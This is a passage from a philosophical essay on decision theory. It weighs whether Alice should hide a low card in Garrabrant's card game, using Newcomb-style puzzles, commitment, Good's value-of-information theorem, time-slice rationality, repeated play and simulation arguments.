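Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls Arntzenius and his co-authors' defence of standard decision theory the Binding Principle. He says "binding" could mean either an extra option, like the drawer, that takes the later choice away from Alice, or the willpower to make a plan and invariably follow it. Only the extra option can help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. Willpower adds nothing if the agent's plan agrees with the theory, and if the plan conflicts with the theory, the agent has to abandon one or the other.

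Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, and one of his concerns is that it would excuse too much. Critics of causal decision theory object that its followers miss out on money in Newcomb's problem. But a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction. Under the Binding Principle, ending up poorer when she can't bind herself would therefore no longer count against her theory.

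At most, the principle shows that Alice's 50 cents should not count against the node view. She would still need another argument that showing the card is right.

### Can a plan be a reason?

Arntzenius and his co-authors allow one use for plans that don't bind the agent. Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so on each occasion he may as well say "0". If forming an intention at the start would make him more likely to keep saying "1", they think he would be irrational not to form it. The intention influences what Fred later does when he is indifferent, but doesn't give him a reason to do anything that would leave him worse off.

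McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier think a plan can give him such a reason. Both apply their view to a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before the time comes to drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

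Most people would happily be ill for a day for $1 million, but the billionaire pays you for intending to drink, not for drinking. By the afternoon, when you are due to drink, you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know that you are rational, you can foresee that you won't drink. You can't intend to do something you are confident you won't do, so you don't get the money.

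Gauthier and McClennen reply by changing what counts as rational. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. To be rational is to follow the way of deliberating that best serves your concerns.
2. If you always choose the action that best serves your concerns, you can't form the intention, and you miss the million.
3. If you stick to plans that you did well to adopt, you can form the intention, and you end up with $1 million and a day's illness.
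4. Therefore, the rational way to deliberate includes sticking to such plans, and you should drink the toxin.

Many philosophers find the conclusion hard to believe. Someone who distinguishes rational acts from useful dispositions will reject the first premise, because the best way of deliberating might sometimes recommend an irrational act. Gauthier and McClennen can answer that their kind of agent gets the million by being rational rather than by suppressing its rationality.

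Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same issue, but the pull towards following through is stronger. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, the July 2026 post that looks to loyalty to one's past self for a reason to hide, retells it with Omega as the driver. You are dying of thirst in the desert and have no money on you. Omega will drive you to the city only if it predicts that you will pay it $1,000 once you arrive, and it can't force you to pay. Omega has driven you to the city, and you are now at a cash machine.

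Under both causal and evidential decision theory, you should keep the money, since you are already safe. But if Omega can tell that you would keep it, it leaves you in the desert. The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying the fare corresponds to leaving the other $1,000 behind. If you value your life at $1 million and Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, being someone who pays is worth $979,010 more from the root than being someone who doesn't, as in the version with boxes. Gauthier and McClennen's argument implies that a hitchhiker who got her ride by sincerely resolving to pay should now pay.

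An Alice who planned to hide her card could try the same argument, but her plan has done less for her. The person about to drink the toxin has a million dollars that she wouldn't have had without the plan, and the hitchhiker has her life. If Alice draws a Low card and hides it, she loses 25 cents, whereas without the plan she would have shown the card and lost nothing. She did well to adopt the plan if we judge it by what she could expect before the deal, but not if we judge it by how things turned out. The toxin puzzle doesn't help us choose between these measures, because nothing in it depends on chance.

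Michael Bratman's account of planning helps Alice even less. He thinks there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan unless there is a problem with it, and that a planner should avoid changes she will later regret. This explains why Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" should stop. He wears a device with a dial that controls an electric current, and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up one setting. Each increase is too small to feel, and he can never permanently turn the dial back down. He prefers each step, but together the steps lead to agony, so he has good reason to plan a stopping point and keep to it. He will regret giving up that plan, whereas Alice saves 25 cents if she gives up hers after drawing a Low card, and has nothing to regret.

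Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys other defences of resolve, including the idea that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan you have made. Alice could then hide the card without reopening the question, but in Garrabrant's game she is already asking what to do.

More importantly, Garrabrant's Alice may never have made a plan, in which case a view on which plans give reasons gives her no reason to hide. Its defenders could say that she should follow the plan she would have made, but this is Meacham's cohesive decision theory again, and her reason no longer comes from a plan she actually made. Or they could fall back on the first premise, which mentions only the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns. But the best way leads her to hide if it is judged before the deal, and to show if it is judged once she holds a Low card, so they would still have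 to say why the earlier judgement should count.

### Who gets the benefit

The hitchhiker and the player with a Low card both pay for a benefit, but only the hitchhiker has received it. Demski's distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness* rests on this difference. He calls a case "all-upside" if the agent itself gains by choosing from an earlier standpoint, and "mixed-upside" if only its other possible selves gain.

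His all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor has predicted, and then it seems to gain by taking both boxes. But the predictor can foresee this and leaves the second box empty. An agent that settles on one box before working out the prediction finds the million in it. The agent itself gets the money, and it doesn't need to weigh one outcome of a coin toss against another.

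A commenter thought that in both kinds of case the gain goes to a different possible self. He proposed asking instead whether the agent would still be in this situation if it were disposed to act differently. It would be in counterfactual mugging, because the coin lands tails regardless, but not in Agent Simulates Predictor, where a different choice would prevent the situation from arising. Demski largely agreed, and added that the all-upside choice replaces some possibilities with definitely better ones, while the mixed-upside choice is a gamble.

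Here is how the cases compare if the predictions are perfect:

| Problem | Cost of following through | Benefit of being someone who does | Does the agent who pays the cost have the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | A day's illness | $1 million | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | Rescue from the desert | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | $10,000 after heads | No |
| Card game | $0.25 | $0.75 with a High card | No |

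The card game is therefore mixed-upside, like counterfactual mugging. Someone could reasonably choose from the root in all-upside cases and from the node in the others. She would judge her choices by how well she does in the situation that actually arises. She would then have no reason to hide a Low card, but she would have a reason to pay Omega at the cash machine, because if she were someone who refused, she would be dying in the desert. She would also avoid weighing her branch against others by probabilities she has since revised. Demski thinks claims of higher expected value in mixed-upside cases are quite subjective because they depend entirely on the agent's prior.

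That last worry is less serious than it looks for Alice if she and Bob share a prior, because always hiding is then best from the root, whatever probability they give to High. But it still applies if their priors differ. If Bob starts with a probability of 1/2 for High and Alice's before the deal was 1/5, she would expect to lose 25 cents by always hiding and 20 cents by showing only Low cards. The root view, like the node view, would then have her show a Low card.

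The distinction is also less sharp when predictions can fail. A few people who would refuse to pay will reach the city because of a wrong prediction, and each of them will be $1,000 better off than someone who pays. The test has to depend on what would very probably have happened to the agent otherwise, and a defender of the node view can object that the agent already knows she was rescued.

The restricted view also doesn't resolve Alice's original conflict, and without the drawer she still loses 50 cents on average. One commenter took this as a reason to adopt the root view in full. Demski was less sure, and suggested that an agent might need two mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that offers a weaker guarantee in the rest. He noted that some proposed theories already handle only the all-upside cases.

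### The great commitment

The July 2026 post takes a different approach to the compromise. Its author proposes leaving the theory of rational acts as it is and moving the disputed advice into a separate subject, "commitment theory". The argument begins with something that both sides accept. If you could make yourself refuse to pay a blackmailer before he predicts your response, you should, because he would then leave you alone. It continues:

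1. There are many situations in which it would be good to have committed yourself in advance.
2. You can't list them all, but you can commit yourself now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to.
3. You should therefore make this "great commitment" as soon as possible, before you face any of those situations.

The author considers this tautologically good advice and leaves the exact scope of the commitment to later research. Someone who has made the commitment will pay at the cash machine. In MacAskill's bomb case, she will even take the box with the bomb if her past self would have accepted the tiny risk. She can agree with the node view that these acts are irrational and still perform them, out of something like loyalty to her past self. The author thinks that people can commit themselves in this way by thinking about it, as when someone resolves at night to get up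 early and then does so without feeling like it.

If Alice made the great commitment last year, she should hide a Low card today, even if she had never heard of the game then. This is an advantage over specific plans, which fail in situations nobody foresaw. But the proposal doesn't help Alice if she has made no commitment and already holds the card. She has to judge commitments by what she knows when she makes them, so she would make an exception for this game, just as she would if Demski asked her to choose a method for the future.

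The proposal also has the timing problem, because a causal decision theorist sees no point in changing once someone has studied her. According to the post, this hardly matters for people, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough to detect the difference. But Bob may have been predicting Alice that closely.

Some replies concerned how vague the commitment is. One reader asked whether he had just committed himself to always saying $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Another was disturbed that the post had invited him to commit on a count of three, before he had thought it through. A third said he would not take the bomb if he actually faced it, unless he could suppose he was only a simulation whose choice would protect the real person.

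Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which they should always do what is rational. The author answered that the reframing was meant to help people agree on smaller claims first, and that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai was willing to consider this, but worried that a compromise adopted to persuade people would make the concept more confused in the long run.

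The author doesn't regard commitment theory as the final answer either. It is a starting point for discussion in *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series the post belongs to. The author then argues that the full theory makes sense only with certain metaphysical claims, and that those claims are true.

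## Whether a predictable conflict with one's earlier plan is a fault

Drawers, resolutions and great commitments all help Alice manage a conflict between the plan she likes before the deal and the choice she will want to make with a Low card. The two sides first disagree about whether this conflict is a fault in how she decides. If it is, she should decide differently, and then she won't need such help. Otherwise, she has nothing to correct and can use the help when it is available.

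### What Alice would pay before the deal

Suppose that Alice always chooses from the node, and that she and Bob both know it. Before the deal she expects to lose 50 cents, or 25 cents if she uses the neighbour's drawer, so she would pay up to 25 cents to use it. If the card is High with probability h, she expects to lose h dollars without the drawer and h² dollars with it, so the drawer is worth h − h² dollars to her. That is 9 cents if one card in ten is High, and at most 25 cents, when h is 1/2.

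She doesn't need the drawer if she can avoid seeing her card. If she shows a card she hasn't looked at, she loses a dollar half the time, for an expected loss of 50 cents. If she hides it, and Bob knows she hasn't looked, he learns nothing, so he says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Hiding the card has the lower expected loss given everything she knows, so she does it without having to be forced. She would therefore pay up to 25 cents not to see her card.

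She gains nothing by not looking if Bob wrongly thinks she has looked. He will then assume a hidden card is High, so hiding it will cost her a dollar. Her best choice is to show it without looking, for an average loss of 50 cents, the same as if she had looked.

A secret look, on the other hand, would help her. Bob would still say 1/2 about a hidden card, so she could show a Low card for nothing and hide a High one for 25 cents. Here are her expected losses before the deal:

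| What Alice does | Bob assumes she hasn't looked | Bob knows whether she has looked and how she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hides her card without looking | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Looks, then chooses from the node | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Looks, then hides either card | $0.25 | $0.25 |

### Free information that does harm

Paying to avoid learning something seems odd, and a well-known theorem counts against it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who will make good use of free information never lowers her expected utility by getting it before she chooses. Her expected utility rises if the information might change her choice for the better.

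In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms reduces the proof to a change in the order of two operations, averaging and choosing the best act. In terms of losses, an agent who chooses without looking must pick one act and accept its loss averaged over the possible results. An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and her expected loss is the average of the losses from those acts. This average can't be higher than the first agent's, because she could pick the same act whatever the result.

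In the factory with the faulty pumps, inspection lowers the expected loss from $20 a pump to $14. The manager should therefore accept a free inspection, and would gain from one that costs less than $6 a pump.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on all the evidence to one based on part of it. If a probability is just a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that an agent does better, in expectation, by acting on the fuller evidence. Because Ayer was asking about evidence the agent already has, Good added that consulting one's own records is an observation, and usually a free one.

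The node view relies on the rule that an agent should use all its evidence. Good justified this rule by calculating the agent's expected utility from the root, before the evidence comes in. In the card game, the same calculation gives Alice a reason not to look. Someone who holds the node view can still treat the rule as a basic requirement that needs no such justification, but she can't cite Good's argument for it here.

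The theorem fails for Alice because one of its assumptions is false in her case. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state this assumption as the condition that making the observation doesn't affect anything on which the success of the agent's acts depends, although it may change her beliefs about those things. Skyrms illustrates the point with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and keeps assuring Abbott that it is. When they need it, he says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, so his test has used up the match.

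Alice's look changes Bob's announcement, just as Costello's test changed the match. Bob says 1/2 about a hidden card if he knows she hasn't looked, and 1 if he knows she has. Good's proof also assumes that the agent will update correctly and then choose the best act given her new evidence. Alice meets that condition, and because Bob knows she does, looking increases her expected loss.

A case in Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has a similar structure. You must choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she foresaw that you would look, and $2 in the white box if she foresaw that you wouldn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will become confident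 that she foresaw it and take the black box, which by your present probabilities is worth 50 cents. A causal decision theorist should therefore not look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money.

Skyrms describes a case in which only an evidential decision theorist would refuse to look. In the original Newcomb's problem, the experimenter offers a peek into the closed box, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who receive the offer. An evidential decision theorist knows that if he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, and that taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. A causal decision theorist sees no harm in peeking, since it cannot change whether the money is there. But under both theories, Alice should not look if Bob will find out, because her looking would cause him to raise his estimate.

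Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle than "look before you leap", on which an agent should make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. Doing the same thing whatever the answer counts as one way of depending on it. Suppose Alice can program a machine to handle her card, and Bob reads the program. She can choose among four programs, one for each of her policies, and she picks the one that hides either card. The machine does her no harm, although it responds to a card she never sees. Looking at the card herself is different, because once she has looked she will carry out only one of the four policies, and it isn't the one she would have picked.

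If Alice follows the root view, she can look at her card safely, as the last row of the table shows. She gains nothing by looking in this game, but she never has to accept a loss to avoid seeing it.

### Paying for what she could do for nothing

Avoiding information is not a fault when someone else will react badly to your having it. The stronger complaint about Alice is that she pays to prevent her own later choice. Suppose the neighbour charges 20 cents for the drawer. If Alice chooses from the node, she accepts, because 20 cents is less than the 25 cents she expects to save. She then loses 45 cents whichever card she draws. If she had refused the drawer and hidden either card anyway, as the root view recommends, she would have lost only 25 cents, so she is 20 cents worse off with either card.

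The case against her runs as follows:

1. Alice has the same aim throughout, forgets nothing, and learns only what she knew she might learn.
2. If she chooses from the node, she will buy the drawer and lose 45 cents with either card.
3. She could instead have refused the drawer, hidden either card and lost 25 cents.
4. It is irrational to choose in a way that leads, foreseeably, to a result that is worse with either card than another result one could have had.
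5. Therefore, it is irrational for her to choose from the node.

This version of the argument is better than an appeal to her average loss, because it doesn't require weighing a gain with one card against a loss with the other. But it depends on someone offering her the drawer. If nobody does and she gets a Low card, she shows it, loses nothing, and has no reason to wish she had acted differently.

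In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), Brian Hedden uses the term "diachronic tragedy" for such patterns, in which an agent carries out a series of actions although at every point they would prefer a different series. One of his examples, borrowed from Parfit, is a young Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist now and knows that he will be a fervent rightist at 60. He can give $50,000 to the left today and $50,000 to the right at 60. At both ages he would rather make neither donation than have the two cancel out. But at each age he prefers to make the donation available to him then, so he makes both.

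Hedden denies that this is enough to make the nobleman's preferences irrational. He holds that an agent's options are the decisions it can make now. We can ask whether each decision was right, but a series of actions was never one of the agent's options, so the agent can't have been wrong to choose it.

A defender of the node view can use this to reject the third premise. Before the deal, Alice can decide to buy the drawer or refuse it. She can't decide then to hide a Low card later, because she knows she would change her mind. If she refuses the drawer, her expected loss is 50 cents, so she is right to buy it for 20 cents and reduce her total expected loss to 45. If nobody offers her a drawer and she draws a Low card, she is right to show it. Neither decision is a mistake, and she loses the extra money because she has no cheaper way to bind herself.

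Ahmed and Salow report the same reply in a dispute about people who would pay a dollar to choose before some information arrives, because they expect to choose differently once they have it. Some writers say these people don't waste the dollar, since they were never going to make the earlier choice for free. Ahmed and Salow don't consider the reply decisive.

It is less convincing for Alice than for someone with a weak will. Nothing prevents her from hiding a Low card except her own judgement that she should show it, and the argument is meant to test that judgement. If she could cite that judgement as a fixed fact about her circumstances, almost any way of choosing could be excused in the same way, including one that leads its followers to buy drawers all day. But the fourth premise has a weakness too, because it assumes that the same Alice is answerable for what she does before and after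 the deal. Hedden has a general argument against that assumption.

### One person at two times

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends the thesis that, for judging rationality, a person at one time is related to herself at another time much as she is related to someone else. On this view, we assess the "time-slice", the person as she is at a given moment. Hedden bases the thesis on puzzle cases in which it is unclear whether someone is still the same person, and on a moderate form of the idea that what it is rational for you to do depends on your own mind.

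*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a requirement as synchronic if it concerns how things should be at one time, and diachronic if it concerns how they should be across time. The paper calls a diachronic requirement irreducible if someone can break it without breaking any synchronic one. Hedden thinks no fundamental requirement of rationality is irreducibly diachronic.

Dynamic consistency looks like a clear example of an irreducible norm on preferences at different times. Before the deal, Alice prefers the plan of hiding. Once she is dealt a Low card, she prefers to show it. Each preference fits what she knows at the time, so any fault could lie only in the combination. On Hedden's view, faulting her for the combination is like faulting two people for disagreeing when only one of them has seen the card.

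DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies the idea to updateless decision theory. He treats you before the boxes are open and you in front of the open boxes as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. He argues that the earlier one should bind the later one if she can, but that merely intending the later one to leave the $1,000 doesn't bind her, just as announcing that you approve of a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. When the pair end up with less money than they could have had, he blames the earlier one's inability to bind the later one.

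DiGiovanni considers the objection that we often get our future selves to do unwelcome things. For example, someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym usually does exercise when she gets there. He answers that once she is there, going home would feel like a waste, so she prefers to stay. He finds it hard to imagine talking himself into anything similar in front of two open boxes with money in them. Another objection is that every decision involves carrying out an intention formed at least a moment earlier. He replies that normally nothing relevant changes in that moment, but Alice's situation changes because she sees her card.

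DiGiovanni also answers Joe Carlsmith's question about the hitchhiker. In the desert, she would gladly have rigged up a bomb to blow off her arm if she failed to pay, so why not skip the bomb and simply pay? DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does, meets her and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. Nobody would expect her to do it. But in this story, the rescue didn't depend on what the mother was disposed to do. If the driver had stopped only because he foresaw that she would burn the money, a defender of the root view would say that she should burn it, and the original disagreement would remain.

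One objection to Hedden is that we need at least one norm that connects different times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes that agents should fill in the details of their partial plans. Someone who has decided to spend a week in Rome, for example, should at some point book a train. Even if this is right, it doesn't support hiding, because the plan to hide either card has no details left to fill in, and Garrabrant's Alice may never have made that plan.

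Time-slice rationality is a good answer to anyone who thinks Alice must hide because she would otherwise disagree with her earlier self. It is a weaker answer to the root view, which need not depend on an earlier self. Under Wei Dai's rule, the agent consults its prior and its list of policies at the moment of choice. This is a requirement on Alice at a single time, so a follower of Hedden could accept it. DiGiovanni rejects the rule for a different reason. The policy of leaving the $1,000 does best only under a prior that leaves the boxes' contents uncertain, and someone looking into the boxes is no longer uncertain. He says that insisting she use that prior assumes the updateless view without arguing for it.

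He allows that it might be useful to convince yourself in advance that updatelessness is rational, but he worries that people overestimate how much their intentions bind them. Someone who thinks she has committed herself, but could still have decided otherwise, may suffer the disadvantages of a commitment without getting the benefits. For Alice, this would mean hiding a Low card from Bob when he had never believed she would hide one.

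### Counting the winnings

Defenders of the root view can set aside the question of consistency and point to the results. The players who hide their cards keep more of their money. Split by card, the losses are:

| Card | Someone who always hides | Someone who shows only Low cards | Difference for the hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.25 | $0 | $0.25 worse |
| High | $0.25 | $1 | $0.75 better |
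| Average | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.25 better |

Both sides accept these figures. As with the blackmailer's victims, they disagree about whether to count everyone or only people in the position the agent has reached, and further counting can't settle that. The hider does better if the High row gets more than a quarter of the weight. On the root view it gets half, and on the node view it gets none once the card is Low. Anyone who says that hiders win or lose has already chosen that weight. Discussing open boxes, DiGiovanni likewise sees no independent reason to measure winning from any perspective but the chooser's.

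Someone who holds the node view may also object that the game is rigged. A player with a High card loses a dollar because of what she would have done with a Low one, a choice she never faced. On this objection, the game penalises a way of deciding, and we learn nothing from that about whether the way of deciding is rational.

The complaint would be fair if Bob punished people for their theories, but he responds only to what Alice would do with each card. If she hides Low cards out of pride, or because a drawer leaves her no choice, he says 1/2 about a hidden card just as he would for a follower of the root view. A host who charged a dollar to everyone who reasons from the root, whatever they did with their cards, would be punishing a theory. As a commenter on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* observes about a similar case, no decision theory could protect its followers from this,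 so it can hardly count against any of them. If the host instead charged a dollar to anyone who would hide a Low card, someone who chose from the root would start showing Low cards.

Yudkowsky and Soares have this distinction in mind when they claim that functional decision theory does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz doubts that the two sides could agree on which problems are fair. A causal decision theorist will say that even the original Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the closed box, which the agent cannot control. Similarly, whether the card game is fair to a player with a High card depends on whether she is answerable for what she would have done with a Low one, which the two sides already dispute.

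### If the game goes on

The case for hiding feels stronger than these arguments make it, and one likely reason is that people rarely play such games only once. Suppose that Alice and Bob play repeatedly, with a new card each round. Bob starts out expecting her to hide every card. If she ever shows him a Low card, he will expect her to show every Low card from then on. Alice still chooses from the node she has reached, but she now cares about later rounds too. Let d be her discount factor, so that a dollar lost in the next round counts as d dollars lost now, a dollar lost in the round after that counts as d² dollars, and so on. We can also read d as the probability that there will be another round.

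She draws a Low card. If she hides it, she loses 25 cents now and can expect to lose 25 cents in every later round. If she shows it, she loses nothing now, but from the next round on she will lose an average of 50 cents. The later rounds together have a weight of d + d² + d³ + …, which is d/(1 − d). Hiding is at least as good if the 25 cents she pays now is no more than the extra 25 cents a round that she saves later:

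0.25 ≤ 0.25 × d/(1 − d).

This holds when d is at least 1/2. If d is 0.9, hiding costs her $2.50 in all and showing costs her $4.50.

For other odds, suppose the card is High with probability h. Hiding a Low card then adds h² to Alice's loss now and reduces it by h − h² in each later round, so the condition becomes d ≥ h. If only one card in ten is High, others infer little from her silence, and she will hide her Low cards even with a discount factor as low as 0.1. If nine in ten are High, she needs a discount factor of at least 0.9.

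Bob deters her less if he forgives her sooner. If he trusted her again after two rounds, she would need a discount factor of about 0.62 to be deterred. If he trusted her again after one, she would show the Low card if she discounted the future at all. The arrangement also fails if both of them know which round is the last. She will show a Low card in that round whatever has happened before, and Bob knows it, so she has no reputation to protect in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

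In the open-ended game, the node view and the root view both favour hiding when Alice is patient enough. This explains much of how people feel about secrets. A doctor who is asked whether some politician is her patient will refuse to answer even when the answer is a harmless no, because if she said no whenever she could, people would know what her silence meant. We respect her for this and think badly of a colleague who reveals such things. She may see it as a matter of honour and never think about later questions, but the habit is still worthwhile because those questions do come.

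In Garrabrant's comparison, an official will neither confirm nor deny a report. Reporters will ask her again, and on some days she will have something to hide, so she can justify today's silence by what she still stands to lose, without giving any weight to a branch that did not happen. The example therefore supports the root view less than it seems to.

Garrabrant ruled all this out by having Alice play only once, as Schwarz did for the victim in his blackmail case. A fairer test of what we think about Alice would be an official who is asked on her last day about a report that happens to be false, when no one will ever connect her answer with anything she or her successors say later. If it still seems that she should keep quiet, that may be because the habit of discretion persists on the last day, or because the secret she might have had still matters.

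## Whether the high card can still matter to someone holding the low one

The High card that Alice might have held could matter to her choice with a Low one in two ways. What she would have done with a High card might change what she loses with a Low one, or the dollar she would have lost with a High card might itself count as a reason. The first doesn't apply in Garrabrant's game, because she loses nothing by showing a Low card, whatever she would have done with a High one. For the High card to matter, the lost dollar must therefore count as a reason in a way that someone who chooses from the node could accept.

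### She may be a simulation

One argument that the High card still matters is that Alice hasn't ruled it out. Bob is very good at reasoning about her, and he might do it by simulating her seeing a Low card. When Alice sees a Low card, she might be the simulation, so she can't be sure that the real card is Low.

The argument is simplest in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega finds out what you would have done after tails by simulating you being told that it landed tails. Someone with your thoughts then hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands. After tails it is you, and after heads it is the simulation. If you can't tell which you are, you should give each a probability of one half. If you are real, paying costs you $100. If you are the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real you $10,000. As long as you care about the real person's money, paying is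 worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = +$4,950.

The calculation is the same as from the root, but you do it at the node, using everything you know. A causal decision theorist can accept it, because a simulation that pays causes Omega to hand over the money. Paying is worthwhile if the probability that you are the simulation is above only 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

In the card game, Alice needs a stronger suspicion that she is a simulation to justify hiding her card, because the possible loss and gain are closer in size. If she is real and Bob expects her to hide a Low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents. If Bob is simulating her while the real Alice holds a High card, hiding saves the real Alice 75 cents. She should hide if she gives the second possibility a probability above one quarter.

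The argument also depends on whose money the simulation cares about. Suppose it cares only about its own, and Omega will switch it off once it has answered. The simulation then gains nothing by paying, so your expected gain from paying is ½ × $0 − ½ × $100 = −$50, and you should refuse. Similarly, the argument gives Alice a reason to hide her card only if she wants the real Alice to keep her money, even if she herself is the simulation.

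### When such beliefs lead to the best policy

If a causal decision theorist in the original Newcomb's problem gives a probability of one half to being the predictor's simulation, and cares about the real agent's winnings, they value taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both. Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs of this kind that would lead a causal decision theorist to the policy that is best from the root in any problem where others respond to the agent's policy.

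The agent assigns probabilities as a thirder does and applies the test used to resolve the absent-minded driver problem. A policy passes this test if the agent can't gain by changing only its present action.

Their first theorem covers cases in which others behave as if they had run the agent a fixed number of times and responded to what it did. A policy then passes exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its expected payoff from the root. The best policy from the root always passes, but a worse one may pass too.

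A small change to Nesov's problem produces such a case. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails, and after heads pays only $100, and only if two separate simulations of you both pay. Someone who always pays loses 50 cents on average, so the best policy is to refuse. But if you expect to pay, you will think it twice as likely that you are one of the simulations as that you are real. As a simulation, you can count on the other one to pay, so your own payment secures the $100. Paying is then worth

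⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33,

and you carry on paying. Had you expected to refuse, you would have carried on refusing, because a single simulation that pays achieves nothing.

The card game can trap Alice in the same way. Suppose that she always hides a High card, and that before the deal Bob runs one simulation of her holding a Low card. If the simulation hides the card, he will say that a hidden card has probability 1/2 of being High. If the simulation shows it, he will say 1. When Alice sees a Low card, she considers it equally likely that she is real, that she is the simulation and the real card will be Low, and that she is the simulation and the real card will be High.

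| Who Alice might be | If she expects to hide, the effect of showing | If she expects to show, the effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| The real Alice | Saves $0.25 | Costs $1 |
| The simulation, and the real card is Low | Costs $0.75 | None |
| The simulation, and the real card is High | Costs $0.75 | Saves $0.75 |
| Average | Costs about $0.42 | Costs about $0.08 |

Alice should hide if she expects to hide and show if she expects to show. The possibility that she is being simulated therefore gives her a reason to hide only if she already expects to. In Nesov's original problem, by contrast, paying is better for you whatever you expect to do.

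### A Bob who only reasons

Bob may know Alice's character and work out what she would do, as people do with their friends. Garrabrant doesn't say that he simulates anyone. Cooper and colleagues show that the mathematics works without simulations, provided the behaviour of others changes smoothly with the agent's policy, without jumps or corners. The agent then gives some probability to being located in someone else's decision, weighted by how strongly that decision responds to its policy. The same condition determines which policies pass, so the policy that is best from the root is again among them. The result also holds for an agent that may see different things, if it considers each observation in turn and holds fixed what it would do after the others.

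This gives a better result for Alice than the single simulation did. Suppose again that she hides High cards and shows a Low one with probability r. A Bob who knows this says 1/(2 − r) about a hidden card. Alice cares only about her average loss, so Bob can charge her a dollar with probability equal to the square of that number, instead of charging her the square itself, and it makes no difference to her. That probability changes smoothly with r, so the theorem applies. Her expected loss from the root rises steadily as r goes from 0 to 1. Any policy that sometimes shows a Low card would improve if she showed it slightly less often, so always hiding is the only policy that passes. An Alice who expects to show now has a reason to change, because this Bob responds to small changes in her policy and not just to the outcome of one trial run.

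The difficulty is that the theory lets Alice hold many different beliefs about whether she is real. Suppose she expects to hide. She can assign a probability of 1/3 to being the real Alice and 2/3 to being somewhere in Bob's thinking. She can also assign 3/5 and 2/5, if she makes up for the lower chance of being in Bob's thinking by supposing that her choice would affect him more if she were. Both assignments lead her to hide, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many would do. But whether Alice is a real person holding a real card looks like a question of fact, and one would expect her evidence to favour some answers over others. The theory requires only that the probabilities produce the right policy when combined with suitable assumptions about her influence.

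Cooper and colleagues suggest, as a justification, that whether an agent should identify with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. If a prediction always matches what the agent does, the agent could treat the prediction as a copy of itself. This is easier to accept when Bob builds a detailed model of Alice's mind than when he thinks "Alice keeps secrets, so she will hide it", because the second thought contains no copy of Alice looking at a card. If Alice is sure that Bob reasons only in this second way, she can look at her Low card, conclude that she isn't part of his reasoning, and again leave the High card out of her calculation.

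Cooper and colleagues also prove that if others' behaviour can jump when the agent's policy changes slightly, there are problems in which no reasonable assignment makes the best policy pass. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a position that can't arise. Bob's belief has one such jump. He has no hidden cards to judge if Alice shows every card, but if she starts hiding a few Low cards, he will say 0 about a hidden card, and if she starts hiding a few High ones, he will say 1. We therefore can't use the theorem for smooth cases to determine whether an Alice who shows everything has a reason to stop.

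Even when the simulation argument succeeds, it only gives Alice a reason to think that the High branch may be the real one. It doesn't show that an unrealised branch matters. Someone who holds the node view can hide the card without departing from that view, and will go back to showing the card if she becomes convinced that nobody is simulating her.

### Caring about the branch that did not happen

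Alice might instead accept that her card is Low and still care about the High branch. If she weights a dollar lost there at w and a dollar lost here at 1, hiding costs 25 cents and saves 75w cents, so she should hide if w is above 1/3. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging you should pay if a dollar on the heads branch matters to you at least one hundredth as much as a dollar in your hand.

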